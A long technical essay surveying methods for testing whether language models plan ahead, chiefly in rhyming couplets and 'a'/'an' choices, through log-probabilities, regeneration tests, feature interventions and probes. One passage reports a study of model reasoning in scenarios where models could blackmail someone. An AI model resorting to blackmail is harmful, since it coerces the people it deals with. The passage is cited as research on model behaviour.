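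The main risk is that no two words mean exactly the same thing. "Rock" is also a kind of music, so a model might expect different sounds after it. Putting both sentences in a prose story, where nothing has to rhyme, controls for this. If "rock" raises the probability of "ticking" by the same amount in prose, the rhyme isn't responsible. Maar and colleagues avoid the problem by altering the model's activations instead of the wording, but this requires access to the model's internals.

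Log-probabilities are also harder to interpret in tuned models. If a model gives the same next word a probability of 0.98 after either line, there is little room for the probabilities to differ. The model might also never write the fixed opening itself, in which case its probabilities there may be a poor guide to its usual behaviour. Large log-probability differences for very unlikely words can have almost no effect on what the model writes, so it's safer to weight each difference by the word's probability, as KL divergence does.

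A negative result can be more decisive than a positive one. Planning backwards on these lines would make the model's intermediate words depend on the rhyme. If a large enough test shows no such dependence at any position, the model isn't planning backwards on lines of this kind, whatever a probe finds in its activations. It could still be planning forwards, by storing the rhyme early and using it only at the end.

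### The ratio of tuned to base probabilities

By the previous section's formula, a word's log-probability under an ideally tuned model minus its log-probability under the base model is log(V(sa)/V(s)). In that section's example with words A and B, this difference is −0.21 for A and 0.25 for B when β = 1.

The ratio therefore estimates how well the base model's continuations score after that word. A researcher can check this by sampling base-model endings after each of many candidate words and scoring them. If the ratio is high where the endings often rhyme and low where they seldom do, the tuned model's choices depend on how lines end. But the base model and the reward determine these scores, so they don't show what the tuned model computed when choosing a word.

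Real training may miss the optimum. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) proves that if every raw token score is within ε of its ideal value, the model's KL divergence from the ideal distribution is at most 2Tε, where T is the maximum length in tokens. For ten tokens and an error of 0.1, the bound is 2, which is too loose to tell us much about whether the ratio for a particular word is right.

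Rewards also cover more than rhyme. A reward model that scores cheerful poems higher will raise the probability of cheerful words regardless of what they lead to. Comparing the two first lines helps here too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the base model gives "ticking" a probability of 0.05 after "rock" and 0.04 after "stone", and the tuned model gives it 0.11 and 0.03. The log-ratios are 0.79 and −0.29, a difference of 1.08. A general preference for the word would raise both ratios by about the same amount, so it would mostly cancel out in the difference. The remaining difference is evidence that tuning has made the word depend more on the rhyme. It doesn't settle the LessWrong dispute, because putting extra weight on rhymes the model already predicted in advance would have the same effect.

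### "A" or "an" before an unwritten noun

Many different words can lead to the same rhyme, so it is hard to say what a planning model should write in the middle of a line. The choice between "a" and "an" is simpler, and Hanna and Ameisen used it in the most thorough test of this kind so far.

Their dataset contained 108 professions and 350 everyday objects, each with a description that leads up to the name. Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, wrote the descriptions, and the researchers checked and corrected them. Of the 458 names, 353 need "a" and 105 need "an". Each prompt began with one completed example, so that the model being tested would continue in the same form, and stopped just before the article. One prompt has a complete sentence about a therapist and ends with "Someone who heals sick pets is".

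A model that always writes "a" would be right on 77 per cent of these items without planning. Hanna and Ameisen therefore reported recall separately for "a" and "an", meaning the share of items needing each article on which the model ranked it first. All five tuned Qwen-3 models they tested, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, had a recall above 0.8 for "a". The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a", so their recall for "an" was zero. Recall for "an" was higher at 4 billion parameters and higher again at 8 billion, but exceeded 0.8 only at 14 billion.

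The smaller models might have failed because they couldn't work out the noun at all. To check, the researchers supplied the article and let each model write the noun. After the correct article, models above 4 billion parameters produced the intended noun more than 80 per cent of the time, and the smaller ones did moderately well. This check is imperfect because the correct article is itself a clue to the noun. A parallel task, in which the model had to write "is" or "are" before the number of animals left in a group, gives clearer evidence. Small models got the number right whichever verb they were given, but when they had to choose the verb themselves, they wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction when they reached the number, but they didn't use the result to choose the verb, which is what we would expect if they were improvising.

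Log-probabilities can reveal more than the top-ranked word does. Suppose a model gives "an" a probability of 0.05 before *accountant* and 0.01 before *therapist*. It will choose "a" both times, so its recall of "an" will be zero, even though "an" is five times as likely in the first case. Recall may therefore make the change with model size look more abrupt than it is. A more sensitive measure is log P(an) − log P(a), compared between nouns that need "an" and nouns that need "a".

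The model may favour a different noun from the expected one, or put an adjective before it, as in "a qualified accountant", where "a" is correct. One way to allow for this is to get the model's preferred noun from a prompt that needs no article, such as "Job title:", and score the article against that noun. If the model gives "accountant" a probability of 0.8 there but gives "an" only 0.1 in the sentence, it is making little use of the noun when it predicts the article.

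### Checking the mechanism behind the article

A model could also choose "an" without representing the noun. Descriptions that mention financial records may often precede "an accountant" in its training data, so the model might have learned a direct association between such descriptions and "an". To test this, Hanna and Ameisen looked inside the models with *transcoders*, auxiliary networks that each imitate part of a layer and express its computation as a large set of features, most of them inactive at any moment. Ideally, each feature responds to one concept.

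The researchers found that features for the unwritten noun were active at the word "is". In the accountant example, these features activated others that promote "an". To test many items automatically, they counted a feature as a planning feature if it raised the probability of the planned word or its first part, or if the word appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most strongly. They then changed these features in two ways.

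On items the model had answered correctly, the researchers set the planning features to zero. This lowered the probability of the correct article, but only when it was "an". On items the model had got wrong, they multiplied the features by five. This sharply raised the probability of "an" where it was correct and had almost no effect where "a" was correct. This also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which often chose the wrong article without intervention. Setting other, randomly chosen active features to zero occasionally did some harm, but multiplying them didn't help.

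The difference between the two articles makes sense if "a" is the default. A model can write "a", the more common article, without information about the noun, but it needs that information to write "an". The middle-sized models' failures fit this explanation. These models had many planning features active on the "an" items they answered correctly and noticeably fewer on those they got wrong, whereas the 14-billion-parameter model had many active in both cases.

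The researchers also tested whether the *accountant* features raise the score of "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. They repeated the interventions while holding all other features fixed, which left only this direct route. The effects were much weaker, and multiplying the features did harm as often as it helped. The noun features apparently work largely through other features that select the article. Hanna and Ameisen also argue that the model doesn't treat "an accountant" as a single stored phrase, because the models with "is" and "are" show similar mechanisms and "is 1 dog left" is unlikely to be stored whole.

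The same approach worked less well in Spanish. On 411 nouns that take *el* or *la*, recall of *la* never rose above 0.6, and the researchers found few planning features to change. The ability they measured in English is therefore fairly specific.

Tuning had no consistent effect. On the "a" and "an" task, the base Qwen-3 models had slightly higher recall of "an" than their tuned versions at every size from 1.7 billion parameters up. On the "is" and "are" counting task, the tuned models did much better, and only they reached high recall of "is". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that each version does best on material like its training data, since the article task resembles ordinary text and the counting task resembles the mathematics used in tuning. If tuning had simply made the models better at planning, it should have helped with both tasks.

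### Equal probabilities from different computations

The feature experiments supplied evidence that the article choices alone could not, because any set of output probabilities could come from more than one computation. Suppose that, after "And listened for the", the first of two imaginary models considers three possible endings for a line that must rhyme with "rock".

| Planned ending | Probability of the plan | Probability of "ticking" under that plan |
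|---|---|---|
| clock | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| shock | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| dock | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The first model's overall probability for "ticking" is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.11. The second model has no representation of any ending. It has learned that "ticking" often comes up in verse after a line ending in "rock", and it also gives the word a probability of 0.11. If the two models assign the same probability to every word in every context, they will give identical results on all four tests, and only an experiment on their internal computations could tell them apart.

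Blondel and colleagues may seem to offer a way round this, since they set out to explain how next-token models can look ahead. Let q(s, a) be a model's raw score for the token a after the text s. The model exponentiates these scores and divides by their sum to get probabilities. If F(s) is the logarithm of that sum, then

log P(a | s) = q(s, a) − F(s)

For any token except the last, Blondel and colleagues split the raw score into two parts:

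q(s, a) = r(s, a) + F(sa)

The first part, r, is an immediate score for the token, and F(sa) sums up everything that could follow it. They prove that the probability of a complete text is then proportional to the exponential of the sum of its immediate scores. The choice of each token therefore depends on what could follow it. In this sense, they say, the model is inherently able to look ahead, provided it learns the right scores.

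This doesn't show that a particular model plans. The proof treats the scores as a table with an entry for every context, and Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out errors of training and approximation. A real model has to estimate the value of all possible futures using only the text so far. The number of steps needed to compute that value exactly grows exponentially with the length of the text, so a trained model needs some shortcut. The supporting experiments used synthetic models small enough for the researchers to calculate the exact answer.

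Log-probabilities also cannot measure the future term. A service that reports them has already subtracted F(s), the quantity that would look most like a plan, from the raw scores. Adding the same number to every raw score after a given text raises F(s) by that number but leaves the probabilities unchanged. Subtracting F(s) from every score makes the future term zero in every context, and the immediate scores then equal the log-probabilities. The same outputs are therefore compatible with large future terms or with none.

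Log-probabilities can't show which of two models plans more, because different internal processes can produce the same probability. One model might give "ticking" a probability of 0.99 after internally comparing ten possible rhymes and choosing the safest, while another might give it 0.99 from a learned association. A positive result on the paired-line test does show that information from the end of the first line has reached the middle of the second and changed the model's choice there. That choice therefore depends on the rhyme, even if the model never represents the rhyming word.

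### Whether new lines rule out memorised phrases

A model's success on lines that nobody has written before does not fully rule out reliance on memory. Hanna and Ameisen had a model generate new first lines for their couplets to avoid poems from the training data. This is a sensible way to stop a model from reciting a whole couplet, but it does much less against the habit of writing "ticking" after "rock", because that habit needs only one word from the first line.

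People have rhymed *rock* and *clock* many times before, even if "The plumber left his ladder on a rock" is a new sentence. A model could store a list of useful middle words for each final sound. With 500 sounds and 20 words for each, it would need 10,000 associations, which is a small number for a model with billions of parameters. Those associations would work on any number of new lines, so the model would pass the paired-line test without preparing any particular ending.

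Results with invented words are stronger evidence of planning because the model can't have learned the answer as a stock phrase. A prompt could state that in a certain town accountants are called *orvexes* and bakers *drembles*, and then continue with "Someone there who handles financial records is". The names are plural so that the prompt doesn't reveal which article each one takes. If the model writes "an" before *orvex* and "a" before *dremble*, and reverses its choice when the researcher swaps the names, it must have used the first sound of a word that it had not yet written as the answer. A similar test might work in verse, with invented words whose pronunciation the prompt explains, although failure could mean only that the model had misunderstood the pronunciation.

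Success with invented words would rule out memorised phrases as the whole explanation, but it would not show how the model chose the article. The model might represent *orvex* as the coming word and choose the article to fit it, or it might read only the word's first letter from the earlier sentence. The second process uses information about the later word but is much simpler than planning a line of verse.

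### Obtaining the probabilities, or replacing them with samples

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, such as the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Olmo models in the experiments described so far, can read its full probability distribution over next tokens. Access to closed models is more limited and less consistent. In 2025, OpenAI's API could return log-probabilities for up to the 20 most likely tokens at each position, but not for its reasoning models. Google had a similar option for some Gemini models, and Anthropic's API returned no log-probabilities. These terms differ between models, so researchers have to check the current documentation for the exact model they use.

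A list of twenty tokens is usually enough to compare the probabilities of "a" and "an", but it may be too short for adding up the probabilities of all the words that rhyme, since many of them could fall outside it.

When a provider doesn't supply log-probabilities, repeated sampling can replace them. If a word has probability p, its share among n independent samples has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The figures below use this formula with the usual 95 per cent confidence level and, for comparisons, the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference.

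| Purpose | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| Estimate a probability near 0.3 to within 0.05 | about 320 |
| Estimate a probability near 0.3 to within 0.01 | about 8,100 |
| Distinguish 0.03 from 0.11, as for "ticking" | about 160 after each first line |
| Distinguish 0.01 from 0.02 | about 2,300 after each first line |

Measuring the probabilities of common words by sampling therefore takes little compute, especially as each sample needs only one new word. But a token with a log-probability of −10 turns up only about once in 22,000 samples, so sampling can't replace a full table of log-probabilities. Estimating KL divergence from samples needs particular care, because two batches from the same distribution will almost always differ a little, and a word missing from one batch can make the estimate infinite. One remedy is to compare only the more common words, then shuffle the samples between the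 two first lines many times to see how large a difference chance alone produces.

The interface must also let the researcher fix the opening of the second line and sample at a temperature of 1. Some services drop the least likely words, which biases the estimates. Reasoning models may write out possible rhymes before they begin the poem, in which case the samples also measure explicit planning.

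## Completing a line that has been cut short

A researcher who can only sample text from a model can look for planning in the finished lines. If a writer chose the earlier words of a line to lead up to a rhyme, they should make the rhyme easier to guess, even for a reader who has never seen the line. One example from Maar and colleagues is "And stood for years, enduring every trick", which rhymes with a first line ending in "brick". Many readers shown only "And stood for years, enduring every" would guess "storm", which doesn't rhyme with "brick". But over thousands of lines, readers should guess a word with the right sound more often if the writer was preparing the rhyme than if the writer considered it only at the last word.

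Bayes' rule connects this idea to the earlier test with two first lines. Let R be the required rhyme family and m the words of the second line before the last one. Then

P(R | m) / P(R) = P(m | R) / P(m)

The right side compares how often the writer produces m when R is required with how often they produce it overall, the kind of difference the two first lines were meant to reveal. The left side is the factor by which m raises a well-informed reader's estimate of R. If the required rhyme has no influence on m, both sides equal 1 and the reader learns nothing about R from m.

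### The regeneration test

Maar and colleagues used a language model as the reader. They had 20 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, such as *-ight*, *-oat* and *-ee*, all written by the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each rhyme family, the test then ran as follows:

1. The model being tested received a first line under the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and wrote 50 second lines for it. Twenty first lines gave 1,000 couplets.
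2. The researchers deleted the first line, so that nothing indicated a rhyme.
3. They deleted the last word of the second line.
4. The model supplied a new last word.
5. They counted how many of the new words belonged to the rhyme family of the deleted first line, using word lists for each family.

Some of the new words will belong to the right family by luck. To estimate how many, the researchers calculated a chance rate by averaging how often the new endings fell into each of the other nine families. For second lines written to rhyme in *-ight*, those are *-oat*, *-ee* and so on. This rate can mislead for a single family. English has more common words in *-ee* than in *-oat*, so the result for *-ee* will tend to be above its chance rate and the result for *-oat* below. These errors cancel out when averaged over all ten families.

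Maar and colleagues ran the test on 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They had base and tuned versions of every model except the largest Qwen, which was available only in a tuned version. All 23 scored above chance. The Gemma models store about 70 per cent of the rhyming words as single tokens and the others only about half, but the results hardly changed when the researchers kept only first lines whose last word is a single token in every model. They concluded that even the smallest models plan backwards to some extent. A steered version of the test gave similar rates.

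To find where the information comes from, they also blocked Gemma 3 27B's attention to the last word of the first line and to the line break after it. With both blocked, the model could no longer complete the couplets well. With only one blocked, it still could, but its regeneration score was highest when neither was blocked. The score therefore depends on information from the end of the first line, which could be the sound of the last word or its meaning.

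### Lines that are predictable without a plan

The topic of a couplet can lead to a rhyme by itself. Suppose a first line ends in "night". A model may continue with "And all the stars above were shining" because stars go with night, and "bright" is then an obvious last word. A second model that sees only the cut line will also complete it with "bright", so the line passes the test even though an improvising model could have written it. The chance rate doesn't correct for this, since *-oat* and *-ee* have no similar connection to the stars. It would help if the first lines in a family ended in many different words. Maar and colleagues rebuilt some sets of lines in which one ending dominated, but they describe this only for the lines used in steering, not for the 20 test lines.

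Tuned models make the problem worse because their text is more predictable, which strengthens any existing link between topic and rhyme. A base model might follow "shining" with "bright", "down" or "over the hill", while a tuned model writes "bright" nearly every time. The tuned model then scores higher even if neither model plans. Without such a link, predictability does not raise the average score. A model that ended every second line with "in the morning light" would score 100 per cent on *-ight* and zero on the other nine families, an average of 10 per cent, which is the chance rate.

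The results also depend on which couplets are included. Maar and colleagues included every second line, whether or not it rhymed. When a base model drops the poem and begins a commentary, its second line scores at chance level, which lowers the model's average. Their regeneration scores correlate with how often a model rhymes, and the correlations among their measures weaken when they keep only the cases in which the model rhymes reliably.

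Keeping only the couplets that rhyme creates a different bias. A model that improvises will rhyme mainly when the words it has already written happen to leave room for a rhyme. The early words of its rhyming lines will therefore make the rhymes easier to predict, even though the model didn't plan them. It is safest to report separate scores for all lines and for rhyming lines.

A low score doesn't rule out planning either. A poet may choose a rhyme early and still write a line that makes it surprising. A reader who has seen the first line would complete "His hunger was a powerful" with "habit", but one who hasn't would more likely guess "force" or "thing".

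### Separating the writer from the completer

In the published test, each model completes its own lines. A high score can therefore mean that the lines make their rhymes easy to guess, or that the model is good at guessing the last word of a line. A researcher can distinguish these explanations by having both models complete both sets of lines. The numbers here are invented.

| | Completed by the base model | Completed by the tuned model |
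|---|---|---|
| Lines by the base model | 20% | 25% |
| Lines by the tuned model | 40% | 46% |

The gap between the two models is 26 points when each completes its own lines and 20 points when the base model completes all of them. The 6-point difference comes from the tuned model's skill at guessing.

A base model works better than a tuned model as a fixed completer. It has learned from text by other people, so a fragment of verse without any context resembles its training data. A tuned model may treat the fragment as a request and start to answer it. Repeating the test with a completer from another model family helps check whether the first one is unusually good at predicting lines by a related model. If the completer's log-probabilities are available, adding up the probabilities of all the words in the rhyme family gives the same score with less noise than sampling one word at a time.

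### Subtracting a control

A fixed completer doesn't remove the effect of topic. For that, the researcher can give the same writer the same first lines and ask for a second line that doesn't rhyme. The researcher then cuts these lines in the same way and counts how often the new last word falls into the first line's rhyme family. Topic and style stay much the same, but the writer no longer has a reason to prepare a rhyme. With invented control scores added to the first column of the last table, the result might be:

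| Writer | Rhyming lines | Unrhymed control | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| Tuned model | 40% | 30% | 10 points |

The tuned model scores twice as high as the base model, but the requirement to rhyme adds 10 points to both scores, so these numbers don't show that tuning increased planning. They don't quite rule out an effect either, because the answer depends on the scale. Rhyming multiplies the odds of a correct ending by 2.25 for the base model and 1.56 for the tuned one, which makes the base model look like the better planner. The tuned model looks better if the gain is measured as a share of the points each model could have gained over its control, because it gains 10 of 70, or 14 per cent, while the base model gains 10 of 90, or 11 per cent. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before seeing the data.

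The control fails if the writer rhymes anyway, as ChatGPT did when users asked it for other kinds of verse. Discarding the accidental rhymes would also discard the cases in which the topic led to the rhyme, which the control has to measure. Researchers can avoid this problem by using pairs of first lines. For example, the writer produces a rhyming second line for "The traveller sat down upon a stone", and the researcher counts how often the completer's ending rhymes with "rock" instead. The writer composes rhymed verse on the same topic in both conditions, and only the required sound differs.

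Random error is larger than it would be for 1,000 independent lines, because the 50 lines written for the same first line resemble one another. If k is the number of lines per first line and ρ is the correlation between their scores, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)ρ. With k = 50 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the factor is 5.9, so 1,000 lines carry about as much information as 170 independent ones. The standard error of the tuned model's excess then rises from about 2 points to about 5, so an excess of 10 points is only about two standard errors above zero and is less certain. Adding first lines reduces the error much more than sampling more lines for each one. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, recommends that researchers report the smallest effect their design could have detected, which would be useful here too.

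The rhyming lines and the controls should also have the same number of words, because longer lines give the completer more clues. A line may also contain the rhyming word before its end, which may lead the completer to repeat it. Jacopin ran into this problem after altering a model's activations to insert a word into lines of verse. The number of lines ending in that word's rhyme family seemed to rise from 21 to 38 out of 720. When Jacopin left out lines in which the word had already appeared before the end, the count instead fell from 20 to 4.

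The last check is for stock phrases, since nearly any model will complete "in the middle of the" with "night". A researcher can look up the last four or five words of each line in a large collection of text, then calculate the score with and without the lines that end in common phrases. Both scores are useful, because a model planning a rhyme in *-ight* may choose "in the middle of the night" for its rhyme.

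### Cutting the line in several places

Removing only the last word tests planning over a very short distance. Cutting the line two, three or four words before its end, and letting the completer write the rest, shows how early the words begin to favour the rhyme. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the words of the second line, the contribution of word t is

log P(R | w₁, …, wₜ) − log P(R | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a completer gives words in *-ick* a probability of 0.01 as the ending of a line when given none of the line. It is still 0.01 after "And stood for years", then rises to 0.02 after "enduring" and 0.20 after "every". The contributions are 0, 0.69 and 2.30, so more than three quarters of the information about the rhyme comes from the word just before it. A model that produced only lines like this would be preparing its rhymes very late.

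Linguists use a similar quantity for human speech. *Back to the Future* (2025) measures how strongly a word is associated with the words after it, given the words before it. The study found that the predictability of both past and future context affects which words people choose and how long they take to pronounce them, and it connects the effect of future context with the speaker's goals. It argues that an older measure, which predicts each word from the later words alone, leaves out the context in which the speaker chose the word. The same applies to verse, where a reader can infer little about the rhyme from "every" without the earlier word "enduring".

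However, an association with later words is not enough to show planning. "Ticking" makes "clock" more likely even if the writer chose "ticking" at random, so each point where the line is cut needs its own control.

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) applies repeated cutting to whole answers. The method samples many continuations from different points in a text, records how the distribution of final outcomes changes, and uses a statistical model to detect abrupt shifts. With the first line left in place, this could show where a couplet becomes likely to end in *rabbit* rather than *habit*. But a shift at "starving" would not show whether the language model wrote that word because it was already planning to end on *rabbit*, or wrote it by chance and then ended on *rabbit* because it fitted.

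Cutting at every word also requires many samples. With 200 lines of eight words and 100 continuations from each word, a researcher needs 160,000. *Forking Fast* (2026) reduces the number about fourfold, without losing accuracy in finding the shifts, by pooling neighbouring positions when little changes between them. The reduction would probably be smaller for verse, because a line has so few positions.

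### Finishing another writer's half-line

The opposite test keeps the first line and makes the model finish a second line that someone else began. For example, the model receives "The traveller sat down upon a rock" and then "And in his bag he found". A model that plans ahead might write "a woollen sock", while one that improvises might write "a loaf of" and have no sensible way to rhyme with "rock". A model that often fails in this way may still plan.

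The LessWrong commenter who suspected that tuned models look further ahead doubted this inference. An RL-tuned model has learned to choose words that work after its own earlier words. If it would write a particular half-line only once in a million attempts, it has had practically no training in continuing it. The half-line is off-policy, so the model may complete it badly even if it plans its own lines well.

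The test is also unfair to RL-tuned models when it compares them with base models, which have trained only on text written by others. Hanna and Ameisen mention this training as a possible reason why base models plan little, since the text supplies the right article ("a" or "an") even when the model would have chosen the wrong one. They suggest that models trained on their own outputs may be under more pressure to plan, because they have to continue from their own mistakes. If so, reinforcement learning could improve planning and still lower the score on half-lines written by others, because it gives the model less practice at continuing text it didn't write.

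Experiments on written reasoning support the objection. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026), a model's accuracy fell from 50.3 to 38.3 per cent when it had to continue from the first 30 per cent of a misleading solution. Two versions of the model trained on such openings lost only 3.3 and 6.5 points, while a version with different training and similar overall accuracy lost 16.9. Models that were about equally good at the task thus differed a good deal in their ability to recover from a bad start, and training could improve that ability. However, the models trained on misleading openings gained slightly less from correct ones.

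*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) gave models partial solutions written by other models and found that they often rejected a correct answer in the text, then went on to a wrong one. When the researchers inserted a distracting passage instead, recovery depended heavily on whether the model's own opening paragraph was still there, though that paragraph only restated the question. For verse, this suggests keeping the first few words of the model's own line and replacing the words after them.

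Text that a model did not write may also have too little effect on it. *Thought Branches* (2025) examined the reasoning that models write out in scenarios where they could blackmail somebody or report wrongdoing. Sentences written by hand or taken from other models had almost no effect on the model's final action, because the models tended to ignore them or quickly override them. Replacements sampled from the model itself had much larger effects, and for some kinds of sentence they eliminated the blackmail or the reporting. A model writing a poem might likewise ignore or override a borrowed half-line, for instance by breaking off and starting the line again.

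In the closest published test to a borrowed half-line, Hanna and Ameisen forced only a single word. They gave Qwen-3 models the wrong article, as in "Someone who handles financial records is a", and let them continue. The best models still produced the expected noun in 30 to 40 per cent of cases, although it clashed with the article. Hanna and Ameisen take this as a sign of a strong plan, but it fits improvisation just as well, because a model that works out the noun only when it reaches the noun's position would also ignore the article.

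In the counting task, the small models gave the right number after either verb, but the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models did much worse after the wrong verb. They tended to answer 1 after a wrong "is". By other measures, the 14-billion-parameter model plans better than the small ones, so a score based on failure after a forced word would have ranked the models incorrectly. Other large models may behave differently. When Maar and colleagues added "is" to questions for Gemma 3 27B, the model never changed its answer to 1.

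Rhyming is fragile in base models too. Jacopin tested base models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. They never rhymed when given a bare prompt, but rhymed up to 78 per cent of the time when a suitable poem led up to the missing word. When Jacopin required rhyme words other than those the models normally used, the rate fell to between 1 and 26 per cent.

One way to address the objection is to record each half-line's log-probability under the model and check whether rhyming gets worse as the half-lines become less likely. If the model fails to rhyme even on half-lines it might well have written itself, fragility is a poor explanation. The researcher can also have the model finish the same half-lines as prose. If it writes sensible prose endings but no rhymes, it has trouble with rhyming in particular, though the cause may still be a lack of practice.

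A better design avoids foreign text almost entirely. The model writes a second line to rhyme with "stone", such as "And listened for the ringing of his phone". The researcher removes "phone", changes "stone" to "rock" in the first line, and asks for a new last word. If the model improvises, the words before the gap don't depend on the required sound, so it should find a rhyme for "rock" about as often as it does in lines written for "rock". If it plans backwards, it has prepared the line for a different rhyme and should succeed less often, so a lower success rate is evidence for planning. To check that the swap itself doesn't lower the rate, the researcher can also change "rock" to "block" in the first line when the second was written for "rock", which keeps the required sound the same.

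The objection also largely doesn't apply to the regeneration test, as long as a base model completes the lines, because the tuned model then writes its couplets under normal conditions and never has to continue from an unfamiliar point.

### Requiring a particular last word

A researcher can also specify the ending and have the model write the rest. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) uses prompts such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". When the requested length was up to ten words, nearly all the sentences had exactly the right length. At 24 words, the median error was still below four words.

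The off-policy objection is weak here because the model writes the whole sentence itself in response to an ordinary request. But the task tests only part of planning. The prompt names the last word, so the model doesn't have to find a goal, and it can ignore that goal until near the end. It could write about anything, keep count, and add "through a telescope" when three words remain. Hitting the exact length shows that the model tracks how much of the sentence is left, but it doesn't show that the model chose the early words to suit the ending.

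Cutting these sentences short would reveal more. The researcher asks the model for two versions of a second line that rhymes with "grab it", one ending in "rabbit" and the other in "habit". The researcher then cuts each line at several points and gives the fragments, without the instruction, to a fixed completer. If the completer is more likely to produce *rabbit* than *habit* from the third word of the "rabbit" line, and the reverse for the "habit" line, the model has built the lines around their endings. This test measures what a model can do when someone else chooses the goal. Only the regeneration test addresses whether it sets such goals for itself in ordinary verse.

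### Counting the branches of a search tree

The LessWrong commenter also considered measuring planning by the size of a search tree. The tree starts from the first line of the couplet and branches at each step into every possible next word. A program explores the branches until it finds a line that rhymes. If the model plans well, its most likely branches should lead to a rhyme quickly, so the tree should be small.

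The commenter rejected the idea because such trees fill up with repetitive text and lines that the model would never write. To see how serious this is for a tuned model, suppose that at each of eight positions the model gives its most likely word a probability of 0.9 and four alternatives 0.025 each. The full tree contains 5⁸, or 390,625, lines, and 99 per cent of them use an alternative in at least four positions. In ordinary sampling, the model would write a line like that only once in 200 attempts. The size of the tree therefore depends mostly on how the model behaves in contexts it rarely reaches, where the off-policy objection is strongest.

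Exploring the branches in proportion to their probability solves that problem, but then the program is only sampling lines until one rhymes. If the model rhymes with probability r, this takes 1/r attempts on average, so the measure gives the same information as the rhyme rate. In the earlier example of ideal tuning, the chance of a rhyme rose from 0.26 to 0.49, so the average search would shrink from 3.8 attempts to 2.0, even though tuning had only raised the probability of rhyming lines that the base model could already write.

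## Reading a future word from a model's activations

A researcher can look for a rhyme before the model writes it by recording the model's activations at the end of the first line and training a probe to predict how the second line will end. Commercial services don't provide activations, so probing needs a model with open weights.

### Training a probe and choosing a baseline

The researcher gives the model many first lines and lets it finish the couplets. For each couplet, they store the activations at one position and one layer, together with the word that ended the second line. A linear probe then calculates

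P(word | h) = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the list of activations, W is a table of weights and b contains one number for each word. Softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Training adjusts W and b to give the correct words higher probabilities and leaves the language model unchanged. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new couplets and repeats the procedure at other layers and positions.

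An accuracy figure means little without a baseline. If a tenth of the second lines end in "night", a probe that always answers "night" will be right 10 per cent of the time. A stricter baseline predicts the ending from the words of the first line, without using activations. It's needed because the model computes its activations from those words. If X is the text so far, h(X) the activations and Y the later word, then

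I(h(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is the amount of information that one quantity gives about another. The activations can't contain more information about the coming rhyme than the text does, but they may contain it in a form that is easier to extract. This is also why researchers keep probes simple. A sufficiently complex probe could work out a likely rhyme by itself, even if the model had not done so.

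### Future tokens and future paragraphs

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) looked for information about later tokens in the activations of GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. For example, after "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J predicts "New" and then "York". The researchers tested whether the activations at "in" already contained information about "York". Their most successful method inserted the activations into another prompt, optimised to reveal this information. At best, it predicted the second token ahead correctly in more than 48 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent for a baseline that used only pairs of adjacent tokens.

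The test conditions were favourable because the researchers used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. Their method also supplied the tokens in between, so "New" was already in the text when the model had to produce "York". Much of the success came from text that was easy to predict. Accuracy was 95 per cent where GPT-J was at least 90 per cent confident of its next token, but 26 per cent where it was less than 30 per cent confident.

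In *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*, Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues (2024) used a similar transfer for whole paragraphs. They had Gemma 2 9B write a paragraph on each of two topics, took the activations at the break between the paragraphs, and inserted them into a copy of the model with an otherwise blank prompt. They then measured the distance in meaning between the copy's text and the original second paragraph. The average distance was 0.214, compared with 0.973 without the transfer and 0.303 when the copy received the paragraph's first two words instead. The activations clearly contained information about the second topic, but the prompt had named both topics, so this information could have been a record of the request.

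A follow-up paper, *ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025), found that the result depended on where in the text the activations came from. Using Gemma 2 9B and 20 pairs of topics, the researchers transferred activations from positions around the paragraph break. The resulting text had an average similarity to the second topic of 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The topic had been in the prompt all along, but this method could recover it only when the model was about to write about it. Gemma may have retrieved the topic at that point, which would help it write the paragraph but involve little advance planning.

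They also trained a linear map on the activations of Llama 3.2 3B to predict a numerical summary of the next paragraph's meaning. Text decoded from the predicted summaries had an average similarity of 0.55 to the real paragraph. Text the model wrote after seeing only the paragraph's first five tokens scored 0.50, and text it wrote with the full context scored 0.82.

### The rhyme at the end of the first line

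In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) applied linear probes to verse, testing Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They took 1,200 couplets written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, removed the second lines and had each model write its own. They trained the probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on the other 200. Each probe had to predict the final word of the model's line from the activations at one of three kinds of position: the last word of the first line, the newline after it, or a position in the second line.

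In a control on ordinary text from the Pile, a large collection of documents, the probes' accuracy fell steadily as the target token moved further ahead. At eight tokens, it was indistinguishable from the accuracy of a baseline that used only how common each token was. In the couplets, the rhyming word came an average of eight tokens after the newline, yet the newline probes were far more accurate than the eight-token probes on ordinary text.

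This control shows that the probes can't predict an arbitrary word in a document from eight tokens earlier. It is less useful as a baseline for verse, because the last word of a rhyming line is easier to guess. A fairer comparison would use the frequencies of the rhyming words, or predictions based on the last word of the first line.

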